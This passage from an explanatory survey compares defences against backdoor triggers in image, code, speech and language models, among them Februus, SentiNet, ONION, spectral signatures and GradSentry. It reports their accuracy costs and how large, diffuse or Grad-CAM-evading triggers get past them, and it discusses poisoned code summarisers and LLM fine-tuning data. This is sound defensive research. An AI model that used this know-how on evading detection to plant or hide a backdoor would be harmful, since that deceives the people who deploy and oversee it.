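| Data set | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, Februus | Triggered images, Februus | Attack success rate, Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% |
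| GTSRB | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% |
| BTSR | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% |
| VGGFace2 | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% |

The attack almost disappears in all four cases, and the models classify the repaired images nearly as well as clean ones. Even the remaining 0.25% on CIFAR-10 may have little to do with the trigger. The model misclassified 9.92% of the repaired images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, ordinary confusion would put about 1.1% of the images in the target class, "horse".

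Februus lowers accuracy on clean images. Doan and colleagues describe the changes as small variations in performance, which is fair for CIFAR-10 and the faces. On GTSRB, however, accuracy fell from 96.78% to 95.13%, or about 208 more errors on the 12,630 test signs. The error rate rose by about half, from 3.22% to 4.87%, and the relative increase was nearly the same for the Belgian signs. Almost all inputs to a deployed system are clean, so its users would face the higher error rate all the time, even if nobody ever attacked.

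After the repair, the model handled triggered signs better than clean ones, probably because Februus removes different parts of them. In a triggered image, it cuts out the sticker and leaves most of the sign untouched, while in a clean image it cuts into the sign's most informative part.

Februus also reduced accuracy on clean images more where the heat maps were coarser. Accuracy fell by 1.65 percentage points on GTSRB, where one cell covers a sixteenth of the image, and by 1.44 points on BTSR, where a cell covers about a fiftieth in a standard network of the type used. It fell by 0.61 points on CIFAR-10, where a cell covers a sixty-fourth, and by 0.07 points on the faces, where a cell covers about a two-hundredth. The four data sets differ in too many other ways to establish the cause, but a defender whose network has a coarse final layer should at least check the loss in accuracy before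 using Februus.

The rule is to make the largest cut that loses no more than two points. On faces, a threshold of 0.7 lost only 0.07 points, so a lower threshold would probably have been acceptable too. Doan and colleagues don't explain why they stopped at 0.7.

They also tested several triggers at once on the face-recognition task. In one model, a Vietnamese flag and a British flag both caused misclassification as the same target person, and each appeared in 10% of the training data. Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.01%. In another, each trigger had its own target, and the rate fell to 0.04%. As with STRIP, using several triggers does little to weaken the defense because each image contains only one. But clean accuracy fell more than with a single trigger, from 91.87% to 90.56% in the first model and to 91.02% in the second.

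All of these triggers are compact marks that work on any input. Februus has more trouble with triggers that are large, diffuse or source-specific, and with attacks aimed at Grad-CAM.

### Run time

Doan and colleagues report that, on a desktop graphics card, Februus took an average of 6.32 milliseconds per image for CIFAR-10, 6.49 for BTSR, 8.01 for GTSRB, and 29.86 for the faces, measured over 100 images. The face images are the same size as the BTSR images, so the longer time probably comes from the larger network, a 16-layer VGG.

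These times are similar to the 6.125 milliseconds that Gao and colleagues measured for STRIP with ten blends on GTSRB, though the hardware may have differed. But STRIP can process its blends in parallel, while Februus has to run its steps in order: the model classifies the image, the gradients for the heat map flow back through part of the model, the generator fills the gap, and the model classifies the result.

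Doan and colleagues compare Februus's running times with a limit of about 100 milliseconds for a self-driving car to respond. That limit applies to the whole driving system, so checking one traffic sign would use 6% to 8% of it. The share would grow if several signs were in view at once and the system checked them one by one.

### SentiNet: the same heat map used for an alarm

Doan and colleagues took the idea of locating triggers with Grad-CAM from *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018). SentiNet detects an attack but doesn't repair the image. It covers any attack that is confined to one part of an image and works across many images, including adversarial patches, which need no backdoor.

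SentiNet tests whether the suspicious region still controls the prediction when it appears in other images:

1. Look for other classes that the picture might contain by having the model classify separate parts of it.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM mask for the predicted class and for these other classes. Remove the areas that the other classes also depend on, which leaves the suspicious region.
3. Paste this region onto a set of clean images and count how many of them take the suspect image's label.
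4. Cover the same area of the clean images with an inert pattern, such as noise, and record the model's average confidence.
5. Compare the two numbers with a boundary fitted to the results for clean inputs, and flag the image if it lies beyond that boundary.

Pasting the brown pixel onto clean cars should change the label of many of them, while an inert pixel in the same place would leave the model as confident as before. This combination is suspicious because such a small area rarely controls the label.

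The fourth step is necessary because harmless objects can also change labels. If the suspicious region is a whole dog, pasting it over a picture of a ship will probably make the model classify the picture as a dog. Noise of the same shape also hides most of the ship and lowers the model's confidence, so SentiNet can attribute the label change to the region's size.

For the same reason, SentiNet gets weaker as triggers grow. An inert pattern the size of a large trigger hides much of the clean picture and lowers the model's confidence. A pattern the size of a large natural object does the same, so the trigger and the object become hard to tell apart.

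SentiNet also wrongly flagged 13.1% of clean traffic signs. The paper's text calls these cases false negatives, but they count towards the false rejection rate because the signs were clean. Februus cuts into every clean sign, yet accuracy on its two sets of signs fell by only 1.65 and 1.44 percentage points. The networks and data differ, and the two figures measure different things, but they illustrate a practical advantage of repair. An unnecessary repair does harm only if the model then misclassifies the image, while a false alarm always leaves the user without an answer.

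On the other hand, SentiNet doesn't require training another model, while Februus needs someone to collect clean images and train a generator that suits the task.

Februus is also much faster than SentiNet, though probably by less than Doan and colleagues state. They report 23.3 seconds for SentiNet and 29.86 milliseconds for Februus, a factor of about 800. Chou and colleagues, who developed SentiNet, report about 2.5 seconds, which would reduce the factor to about 84. Either way, SentiNet is too slow for a moving car because it runs the model on many altered clean images for every input.

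### Testing regions by repainting them

Februus and SentiNet both need the model's gradients. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), does not, and it uses repainting to find the trigger as well as to remove it. It divides the image into meaningful regions, uses a separate pretrained network to select candidates, repaints them, and queries the model with each altered version. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious and repaints it in the final image.

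Repainting a real cat's face could also change the label, so a changed label doesn't prove that the image contained a trigger. TRIM therefore relies on its candidate selection to exclude harmless regions beforehand. It also has to query the model once for each altered version, whereas Grad-CAM ranks every region of the image with one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) says Februus neutralises many patch triggers, but recommends using methods that locate patches as a quick first layer of defence, followed by closer inspection of any model that looks suspicious.

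## Where localisation and repainting fail

Februus works only if Grad-CAM marks the whole trigger and the cut leaves enough of the image for the model to recognise. Doan and colleagues tested these conditions with large, split and source-specific triggers. Do and colleagues later tried triggers that cover the whole image, which leave Februus no region to cut out.

### Large triggers and triggers in pieces

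Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on the GTSRB traffic signs until it covered a quarter of the image. At that size, 1.93% of triggered signs still got the attacker's label after the repair, compared with none at smaller sizes. Accuracy fell much more, to 80.61%, compared with 96.64% in the main experiment. The decline began once the note covered more than 14% of the image.

The model misclassified 19.39% of the repaired signs, but only about a tenth of these errors gave the attacker's label. Februus had removed enough of the note to stop the backdoor, but the generator had to fill in a quarter of each sign and often did so incorrectly. Misreading a speed limit still puts a car in danger, even if the error isn't the one the attacker intended.

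Doan and colleagues reply that people would easily notice such a large trigger on a real sign. That is reasonable for a sticker, but an attacker who uploads image files doesn't need to alter a real sign. Large triggers can also be hard to notice. Nguyen and Tran found that people often miss a slight warp of the whole picture.

Splitting the trigger into separate pieces did little to help the attack. On the face-recognition task, Februus reduced the success rate of a multiple-piece trigger from 100% to 0.32%, and the model classified 91.42% of the repaired faces correctly. A heat map can have several peaks, so a single threshold can remove several regions, but this requires the pieces to affect the prediction about equally. With a threshold of 0.7, a piece that reaches only 0.6 on the scaled map would stay in the picture and might be enough to activate the backdoor.

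### Triggers that work only on some faces

Doan and colleagues tested a source-specific trigger, using 50 of the 170 people in the face-recognition task as source classes. The trigger worked on 97.95% of pictures of those people and on up to 17.7% of pictures of others. Februus lowered the success rate on the source classes to 15.24%. With Februus, the model's accuracy was 83.61% on triggered images and 89.60% on clean images, compared with 90.72% on clean images without it.

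When the model has to combine a trigger with the face, the heat map probably covers parts of both. If a feature of the face is the hottest point, the trigger may fall below the threshold and stay in the image. A lower threshold would remove more triggers, but Doan and colleagues found that lowering it reduced accuracy.

The two figures for triggered images probably come from different sets. If they came from the same set, only 1.15% of the images would have received some other wrong label, even though the model misclassifies about 10% of clean faces.

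An attacker who controls training could also try to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM. Doan and colleagues found that this could defeat the removal step, but that it made the backdoor less reliable and the model less accurate and noticeably less confident.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

Do and colleagues tested Februus against the same five attacks they had used on STRIP. Without a defence, all five almost always succeeded. The table shows their success rates after Februus repaired the images. The 20 patches are separate triggers, each with its own fixed position.

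| Trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 96.24% | 12.63% | 21.02% | 42.96% |
| Noise overlay | 100% | 43.59% | 75.75% | 93.27% |
| Photograph overlay | 100% | 92.67% | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| Sample-specific | 92.40% | 49.52% | 70.02% | 99.98% |
| Warp | 80.46% | 98.70% | 70.10% | 97.30% |

If Februus cuts out the hottest quarter of a picture with a noise overlay, the rest still contains the noise, which may be enough to trigger the backdoor. Removing all the noise would mean replacing every pixel, leaving the generator no original pixels to work from. A warp poses the same problem because it bends the whole picture. The lower rates in the table don't mean that the repair worked. After Februus, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's label to 43.59% of images with a noise overlay, but it classified only about 16% of them correctly.

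This test did not replicate Februus exactly. The published code had no script for training the repainting network, so Do and colleagues used a standard function from the OpenCV image library, which fills a hole using the surrounding pixels, without any training on cars or faces. They also chose the Grad-CAM layer and threshold that best restored images with patch triggers, then used the same settings for all the other attacks.

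On the CIFAR-10 model with patch triggers, Februus lowered accuracy on clean images by 49.17 percentage points, compared with 0.61 in Doan and colleagues' experiment. Their rule for choosing the threshold allows a loss of less than two points, so it would have ruled out this setting. Accuracy on triggered images fell less, by 19.57 points. Triggered images also fared better than clean ones in the original tests on traffic signs.

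A trained generator would probably improve the results for clean images and patches. It would not remove the parts of an overlay or warp outside the cut, so the failures against those triggers are stronger evidence against Februus than the losses on clean images. The failure against patches on MNIST is harder to interpret, because Februus should handle a compact trigger well and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't.

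### How the layer and the threshold change the result

Do and colleagues also varied the threshold and the heat-map layer for the patch attack on CIFAR-10. A higher threshold made the cuts smaller, which usually preserved more clean accuracy but let more triggers through. Using a later layer usually had the opposite effect because the marked regions were broader. Only some layers gave reasonably good heat maps.

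The regions are broad because the grid is coarse. In a standard residual network of this type, the last block reduces a CIFAR-10 image to 4 by 4 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. The patches were 5 by 5 pixels. If a patch lies within one cell, removing that cell erases 64 pixels, only 25 of which belong to the patch. If it lies where four cells meet, removing all four erases a quarter of the image. An earlier layer has smaller cells, but its heat map may not point to the trigger.

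No setting can be right for every trigger. The setting that worked best against patches on CIFAR-10 still let 12.63% of patch attacks succeed, and 98.70% of warping attacks. Do and colleagues chose it by comparing settings on triggered images, which a defender wouldn't have.

### Filtering every image

Do and colleagues propose an autoencoder that redraws the whole image without searching for a trigger. It compresses the image into a shorter code and reconstructs the image from that code, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction. The code must keep enough detail to identify the object but lose the details that make a trigger work.

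The simplest version trains on clean, labelled images so that the reconstruction looks like the original and the suspect classifier gives it the right label. The label requirement matters a lot for some triggers. On CIFAR-10, 34.85% of warp attacks still succeeded without it, compared with 4.82% with it.

The variational version adds a penalty on the information in the code. For an image x with label y, the filter F minimises

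−log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁‖F(x) − x‖ + λ₂ · KL(q(z | x), N(0, I)),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, z is the code, and q(z | x) is the distribution from which the filter draws the code for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal one. If the code had exactly the same distribution for every image, it would contain no information about any of them. Averaged over all images, the penalty equals the mutual information between image and code plus a term that can't be negative, so reducing it limits how much of the image the code can hold.

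In the running example, the filter was trained on many clean cars but probably none with a lone brown pixel in the middle. Reproducing the pixel would take up some of the code's limited capacity and barely improve the reconstruction, so the filter is likely to leave it out or blur it. Do and colleagues found that their filters mostly blurred patches, and that this was enough to stop the backdoor.

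The adversarial version trains a second network to generate triggers that, when overlaid on clean images, fool the classifier even after filtering. The filter learns to restore the clean images. At first, the second network tended to produce larger and larger triggers until the filter could hardly learn from the damaged images, so the researchers capped the triggers' strength. This version tends to preserve more detail than the variational one because it learns which changes are dangerous, but it is harder to train.

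The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The losses are in percentage points of clean accuracy, which was about 95% before filtering.

| Trigger | Simple filter: attack success rate | Variational: attack success rate | Variational: clean accuracy lost | Adversarial: attack success rate | Adversarial: clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 2.30% | 2.52% | 7.70 | 2.37% | 5.60 |
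| Noise overlay | 1.01% | 1.22% | 6.43 | 1.14% | 4.87 |
| Photograph overlay | 37.48% | 10.52% | 7.53 | 1.96% | 5.23 |
| Sample-specific | 16.35% | 3.07% | 7.67 | 5.30% | 5.28 |
| Warp | 4.82% | 3.96% | 7.97 | 1.22% | 4.30 |

The filters handle overlays and warps far better than Februus did in the same paper, but they damage clean images. Both advanced versions lower accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and GTSRB. The loss of 4 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 is much more serious because it roughly doubles the error rate for ordinary users.

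Altering the model can preserve more clean accuracy than repainting images. Do and colleagues also tested neural attention distillation, which retrains the suspect model on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 3.9 points. At most 1.81% of attacks still succeeded with four of the triggers, but 35.71% did with patches.

To avoid the damage to clean images, Do and colleagues suggest classifying each image with and without the filter, keeping the original label if the two labels agree and rejecting the image if they differ. With the adversarial filter on CIFAR-10, this gave false rejection rates of 7.9% to 8.9% and false acceptance rates of 0.9% to 5.9%. At a similar false rejection rate, STRIP missed nearly all of the photograph overlays, sample-specific triggers and warps. But this method detects triggered images instead of repairing them, so the user gets no label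 for about one clean image in twelve.

### What a filter needs to work

The filter's design matters as much as the threshold does in Februus. Do and colleagues tried four designs for CIFAR-10. The simplest lost 33 to 41 points of clean accuracy. The most complex had skip connections, which carry detail straight from the input side to the output side, and lost at most 0.27 points. But it also copied the triggers, and over 98% of attacks still succeeded. A defender who compared the designs by clean accuracy alone would choose this one, which stops almost no attacks. The researchers set the strength of the information penalty using triggered images, which a real defender wouldn't have.

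The filters also need labelled data and access to the classifier's gradients during training. For CIFAR-10, Do and colleagues used 7,000 clean images. Training the variational filter on only 350 images, for the same number of steps, increased the loss of clean accuracy from 7.67 to 11.27 points against the sample-specific attack. The attack success rate rose only from 3.07% to 4.67%.

Large triggers cause the same problem for the variational filter as for Februus. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, which cover 28% of a CIFAR-10 image, the filter disrupted the trigger but did not recover the part of the image behind it. Only 5.41% of attacks got past the filter, but accuracy on the filtered images was 55.6 percentage points lower than on unfiltered clean images.

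In the researchers' own MNIST tests, the filters did not perform well against two of the four attacks when each class had its own target, so that a triggered 3 became a 4 and a triggered 4 became a 5. Patches still succeeded 49.67% of the time with the variational filter and 19.31% with the adversarial one, and sample-specific triggers succeeded 63.58% and 23.90% of the time. The researchers nevertheless write that their filters also perform well in this setting.

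### Finding the trigger by hiding most of the image

Masked autoencoders learn to restore images that are missing most of their content. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses a pretrained one, so the defender needs no clean images. Its method, BDMAE, still locates the trigger, but it needs only the suspect model's predicted labels.

1. Divide the image into 14 by 14 squares, hide a random 75% of them, and let the autoencoder restore the hidden part. Repeat this with many different masks.
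2. Give each square one score for how much the restored version differs from the original, and another for how often hiding it goes together with a change of label.
3. Refine the scores with new masks that favour high-scoring squares and their neighbours, since most patch triggers are in one piece.
4. Replace the highest-scoring squares with restored content, combine the results for several thresholds into one image, and classify that image.

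The two scores complement each other. A large, complex trigger usually looks clearly different from the restoration, while a tiny one may barely affect this comparison but still control the label.

Suppose the brown pixel lies in a single square, and the label changes from "cat" to "car" whenever that square is hidden. Each mask hides 147 of the 196 squares, so the trigger's square gets a label score of 0.75. Any other square gets about 0.56, because it also scores whenever a mask hides it together with the trigger. The gap is fairly small, and random variation between masks can obscure it, so the scores need refining.

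Sun and colleagues compared BDMAE, which leaves most of a clean image untouched, with DiffPure, which restores the entire image with a diffusion model. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, the attack success rate was 99.0% without a defence, about 16% with DiffPure and below 1% with BDMAE. They argue that diffusion models often change details throughout the picture, especially if its resolution differs from that of the training images.

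BDMAE is designed only for triggers that occupy a small area. A warp or overlay would remain in all the squares that it doesn't replace. The trigger patch can differ from image to image, which is an advantage over STRIP, but BDMAE has to query the model many times for each image.

### Restoring images with diffusion models

Zero-shot image purification, or ZIP, aims to disrupt the trigger wherever it is in the image. It applies a simple transformation such as blurring to the whole picture, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to restore the lost detail. The defender needs neither clean images nor access to the suspect model. Choosing how much to blur is difficult because light blurring may leave the trigger working, while heavy blurring leaves the diffusion model less of the original picture to work from.

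An independent test found the first of these failures. *BadToken* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that process both images and text, reports that ZIP weakened the backdoors somewhat but did not eliminate them, and that it was less effective against patch triggers.

Other methods vary the treatment from image to image. *SemPurify* describes two of them. SampDetox looks for highly visible triggers and adds stronger noise there before restoring the image, though this noise can again destroy useful content. BDFirewall sorts triggers into three tiers and treats each differently, but needs some clean images to set its thresholds. The paper also discusses a method that trains a U-Net, a type of image-to-image network, to transform the inputs, which depends heavily on clean data with the same distribution as the model's own data.

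*DataElixir* (2023) uses diffusion models to purify a poisoned training set. Purification removes the brown pixel from a marked car but leaves its "cat" label in place. Retraining on such images would no longer make the pixel a trigger, but it would teach the network that some ordinary cars are cats. *DataElixir* therefore also checks the labels, which adds to the computation.

*SemPurify*, published in October 2026, tries to give the diffusion model more information about the picture's content. Before blurring the picture, it runs a separate image-tagging model and keeps both the tags and the more detailed internal features from which that model derives them. A text-to-image model then uses both to guide its restoration of the blurred picture. In one example, a patch trigger made a backdoored classifier label a church as a dog. The tagging model still produced "church", "tower" and "spire".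 The patch added two tags, but neither was related to dogs.

The paper reports that this reliably removes backdoors from classifiers, image-and-text encoders and models that sharpen images. However, its patch triggers were only 2 by 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 by 9 on 256-by-256 images. They cover less than half a percent of the image, compared with 6% for the flower in Doan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, so blurring should disrupt them fairly easily.

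The guidance may also be too general for some tasks. Tags such as "sign" and "road" help restore a traffic sign, but don't specify whether a blurred number was 30 or 50. The internal features may preserve the number, but they come from the image before blurring, so they could also carry traces of the trigger. *SemPurify* found the extracted information largely stable under the attacks it tested. The defender still has to trust that the tagging model has no backdoor.

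## The same ideas for text, code and speech

A stray word in a film review or a click in a recording can serve as a trigger, like the brown pixel, but the defences need more adaptation. Two sentences can't be averaged the way STRIP averages two photographs, and a network that reads a sentence computes a separate vector for each word. Many models also generate text instead of choosing one of ten labels.

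### Spectral scores for programs

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that write short summaries of Python functions. Every poisoned sample had the same summary, which claimed that the function loads safely from disk. They used three kinds of trigger, none of which changed what the program does. The fixed trigger was the same change every time, such as a line of dead code. The grammatical trigger was dead code that varied at random, and the adaptive trigger depended on the program around it. Without a defence, every backdoor worked on 100% of triggered programs, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

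The models are transformers, which compute a vector for each token, so the defender has to decide what represents the whole program. According to Le and colleagues, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found in 2022 that outputs of the encoder, the part that reads the program, worked best. They also got better results with at least ten directions than with the top one alone. A natural score then adds up the squared projections on the first k singular vectors:

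τ = Σ ((features − average) · vᵢ)², summed over i = 1, …, k.

The summaries are free text, so there is no class like "cat" to search within. Each program has to be scored against all the others, and the natural variation includes every way programs differ.

Le and colleagues tried seven values of k from 1 to 50, features from two models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and two deletion rates (10% and 15% of the data). They ran all 28 combinations against nine attacks and retrained the model each time. The table compares the best setting for each attack with the standard one, which uses ten directions and deletes a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate.

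| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, standard setting | Attack success rate, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

The paper states that tuning helped in six of the nine cases and lowered the attack success rate by 41.67 percentage points on average, but its table shows a lower rate in only five. That average is the total improvement divided by six. Over all nine attacks, it is 27.8 points. At a poisoning rate of 5%, some of the gain may come from deleting more data, because the standard setting deletes 7.5% and the tuned settings delete at least 10%. Finding the best setting required test inputs containing the trigger, so a real defender should expect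 a smaller improvement.

The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks succeeded 10.80% of the time on average with ten or more directions, and 97.80% with three or fewer. This fits the lemma behind spectral signatures, since the direction of a small poisoned group may rank well below the directions of natural variation. Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions at higher rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, the averages were 75.86% and 82.23%, each with an uncertainty of more than ten points.

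The defence did best against the rarest poison because, at higher poisoning rates, the samples it missed could still be enough for the attack to work. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the defender deletes nine tenths of the poison along with some clean programs, about 1.2% of the remaining data is still poisoned, and 1% was enough for a perfect attack. The share of poison that a setting removed therefore predicted the outcome poorly (rank correlation 0.31), while the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted it better (0.76). A defender can't compute either share without knowing which samples are poisoned.

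The outcome could also depend on which model's features were used. Against the fixed trigger at 10%, the best attack success rate was 42.11% with CodeBERT's features and 100% with CodeT5's. On the newer 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, using 50 directions instead of 10 halved the success rates of the adaptive and grammatical triggers but left the fixed trigger's unchanged. All six success rates in that test are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that it used very few triggered programs.

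Le and colleagues also suggest a way to guess whether the poisoning rate is high. Identical summaries are easy to predict, so a model trained on heavily poisoned data does unusually well on a test set from the same source. At a 10% poisoning rate, the poisoned models scored about 26 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference summaries, compared with 17.69 for the original model. At 1%, the scores differed by at most about two points.

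### Clusters in a speech model

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) built a system that transcribes a recording and predicts the speaker's gender, age and emotion. An audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, a connector adapts them, and a small language model generates the answer. The researchers planted a separate backdoor for each task, with a typewriter click as the trigger. The backdoors worked on 93.7% to 99.2% of recordings containing the click.

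Activation clustering splits the target class in two, but transcription has no target class because a transcript can be any sentence. For the transcription backdoor, Fortier and colleagues therefore mixed 10,000 clean recordings with 500 poisoned ones and treated the mixture as a class. For the age backdoor, whose target was age 25, they used all recordings labelled 18 to 32. They took the features from the audio encoder, reduced them to 20 dimensions and clustered them with k-means.

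Splitting the recordings into two clusters did not isolate the poison in any of the four tasks. The clusters followed the speaker's gender in every task except the gender task. In the age task, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned, so deleting it would mostly have removed clean recordings of men. This problem did not occur with the merged classes of cats and dogs or of different digits, but this speech model has to distinguish men from women because gender is one of the things it predicts.

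With four clusters, one cluster isolated the poison in every task. But Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, which a defender can't do without knowing which samples are poisoned. The defender would also have to recognise the right cluster. In one cluster of recordings labelled "angry", 84% were of actors saying "It's eleven o'clock", one of the twelve sentences they read for that data set. Someone looking for a compact, unusual group could easily delete this cluster by mistake.

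### Replacing words and mixing sounds

In their follow-up to STRIP, Gao and colleagues extended the blending test to text and audio and called the result STRIP-ViTA. Audio needs little change, because two recordings can simply be added together. For text, the method replaces words:

1. Make 100 copies of the incoming text.
2. For each copy, draw a text from the held-out clean set and rank its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words common in that text but rare in others.
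3. Put the top-ranked words in place of 70% of the copy's words, at random positions.
4. Average the entropy of the model's predictions, as in STRIP.

Blending weakens a trigger in an image, whereas replacing words in a text either leaves a trigger word intact or removes it. A one-word trigger would survive in only 30% of the copies, so their average entropy might not be much lower than for a clean text. Gao and colleagues used longer triggers, spreading seven words over a 100-word film review or ten words over a 150-word consumer complaint. At least one of the seven words survives in about 93% of copies, but all seven almost never do, so the networks must have reacted to parts of the trigger.

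The table shows the false acceptance rate at three false rejection rates. An LSTM is a network that processes a text word by word.

| Task and network | 3% rejected | 1% rejected | 0.5% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on sound | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |
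| Spoken digits, convolutional on spectrograms | 5.45% | 7.80% | 9.35% |

The paper's own image tests with a perfectly reliable trigger did not produce error rates this high at strict settings. The abstract also overstates the results. Its average false acceptance rate of 1.1% for text at the 3% setting matches the average that leaves out the LSTM for complaints. Including that network raises the average to 1.9%. The abstract's 3.55% for audio is the result for one of the two networks, after excluding recordings on which the trigger failed.

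Film reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, which makes the test harder. A negative review filled with words from other negative reviews stays negative, so even a clean review can look suspiciously stable. Gao and colleagues took replacement words only from reviews in the class opposite to the model's prediction. At a false rejection rate of 3%, this lowered the false acceptance rate from 10.3% to 2.05%.

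*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a gentler test called RAP, which inserts a specially prepared word into a text. The word lowers the model's confidence on clean texts but has little effect on triggered ones. This small change is much less likely to remove the trigger by accident.

### Deleting improbable words

The closest text counterpart to Februus is *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which deletes words that make a text improbable. It doesn't need to replace them, because a sentence usually remains readable without a stray word.

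ONION measures improbability by perplexity, using a clean language model such as GPT-2. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | preceding tokens)),

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each token. The suspicion score of a word is the perplexity of the whole text minus the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes words whose score exceeds a threshold. As *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) notes, setting this threshold requires a clean validation set. The language model also has to know the kind of text it judges, so *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but learned from source code.

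Suppose a sentence has ten ordinary words, each with a negative log-probability of 4, and one nonsense word with 14. Deleting the nonsense word lowers the perplexity from e^(54/11), or about 136, to e⁴, or about 55, so the word's score is about 81. If the same word appears among 300 ordinary ones, deleting it lowers the perplexity only from 56.4 to 54.6, for a score of about 1.8. A threshold that works for short sentences can therefore fail on long texts, though this calculation ignores the word's effect on its neighbours.

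In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B, a language model they fine-tuned to answer questions from four data sets. When the triggers were nonsense words, ONION lowered the attack success rate from 84.55% to 5.91% on one data set, but the rate stayed above 91% on the other three. Length may partly explain this, since the questions in one of those three refer to a long passage. ONION failed on all four data sets, with attack success rates of at least 92.62%, when the trigger was the whole sentence rewritten in the style of the Bible, which leaves no single word out of place.

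The model's accuracy on clean questions also fell by 8 to 25 percentage points, probably because ONION deletes rare names that the questions depend on. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ONION and spectral signatures each detected few of the marks that its method hides in code data to prove ownership.

### Filtering data for models that write text

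A language model has no fixed set of labels, but an attacker still wants a particular kind of response. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) clusters the training responses by the TF-IDF scores of their words. Poisoned responses lie close together because they contain similar malicious text, while clean ones are scattered. Clustering a large data set takes a lot of memory, so the method first narrows the data to a smaller set with a higher share of poisoned samples. Because the method uses only the responses, poisoned samples should be no harder to find when the trigger is a writing style than when it is a nonsense word.

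Counting repeated outputs would have found the code and transcription backdoors described above without clustering or a neural network. The same sentence was the summary of up to 10% of the programs, or the transcript of 5% of the recordings. Counting is less useful if the malicious responses vary. Harmless stock phrases, such as polite refusals, also repeat and would need a separate check.

GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, instead examines how each sample would change the model:

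1. Compute the gradient of the loss for one sample with respect to the final layer's weights, which turn features into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns, and compute the 16 largest singular values.
3. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and compute the normalised entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
4. Delete the sample if H exceeds a threshold, which lies in the dip between the two peaks of the scores. If there are no clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7.

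Unlike spectral signatures, GradSentry scores each sample from its own gradient. An entropy near 0 means the sample would change the weights mostly in one direction, and an entropy of 1 means it would change them equally in 16 directions.

Zhao and colleagues explain the high entropy of poisoned samples by their double purpose, since each has to teach both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. Their formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation:

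G = Σ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ, summed over the tokens t = 1, …, T.

Here pₜ contains the predicted probabilities, eₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and hₜ is the feature vector. Each token adds at most one new direction. In all the main experiments, the attack added the same promotional phrase to the answer. If the loss covers only the response, as is common in fine-tuning, poisoned samples could have higher entropy only because their responses are longer. GradSentry would then also flag long, harmless answers. Tests with clean and poisoned responses of equal length could show whether length explains the higher entropy.

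Against this kind of attack, with 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of data set and trigger, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. The reported F1 scores imply that it discarded about 8% to 10% of the clean samples on one data set and less than 1% on the other three. With the automatic threshold, F1 was 99.80% using the gradient of the final layer, but only 25.01% using the best of the small adapters that fine-tuning adds to the model.

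Zhao and colleagues also compared GradSentry with two clustering methods, CUBE, which uses hidden states, and GraCeFul, which uses gradients. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned samples in one data set, but the attack still failed after fine-tuning. When more than half of the data was poisoned, both clustering methods had an average F1 of 50% or less, compared with 98.82% for GradSentry.

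GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample on the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on pretraining data, where a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their lowest poisoning rate was 1%, far above the rates in a pretraining corpus. Their explanation also assumes that the model has already learned the patterns in the clean data, which isn't true at the start of pretraining. A defender might use an existing model to compute the gradients, but would have to trust that model.

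### Models that reason without words

In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied backdoors in language models that reason in hidden vectors and write no intermediate steps for a person or a text filter to read. The attacker controls the training. A linear probe, which is a classifier that divides the feature space with one flat boundary, perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs on a model with 3 billion parameters (AUROC 1.00).

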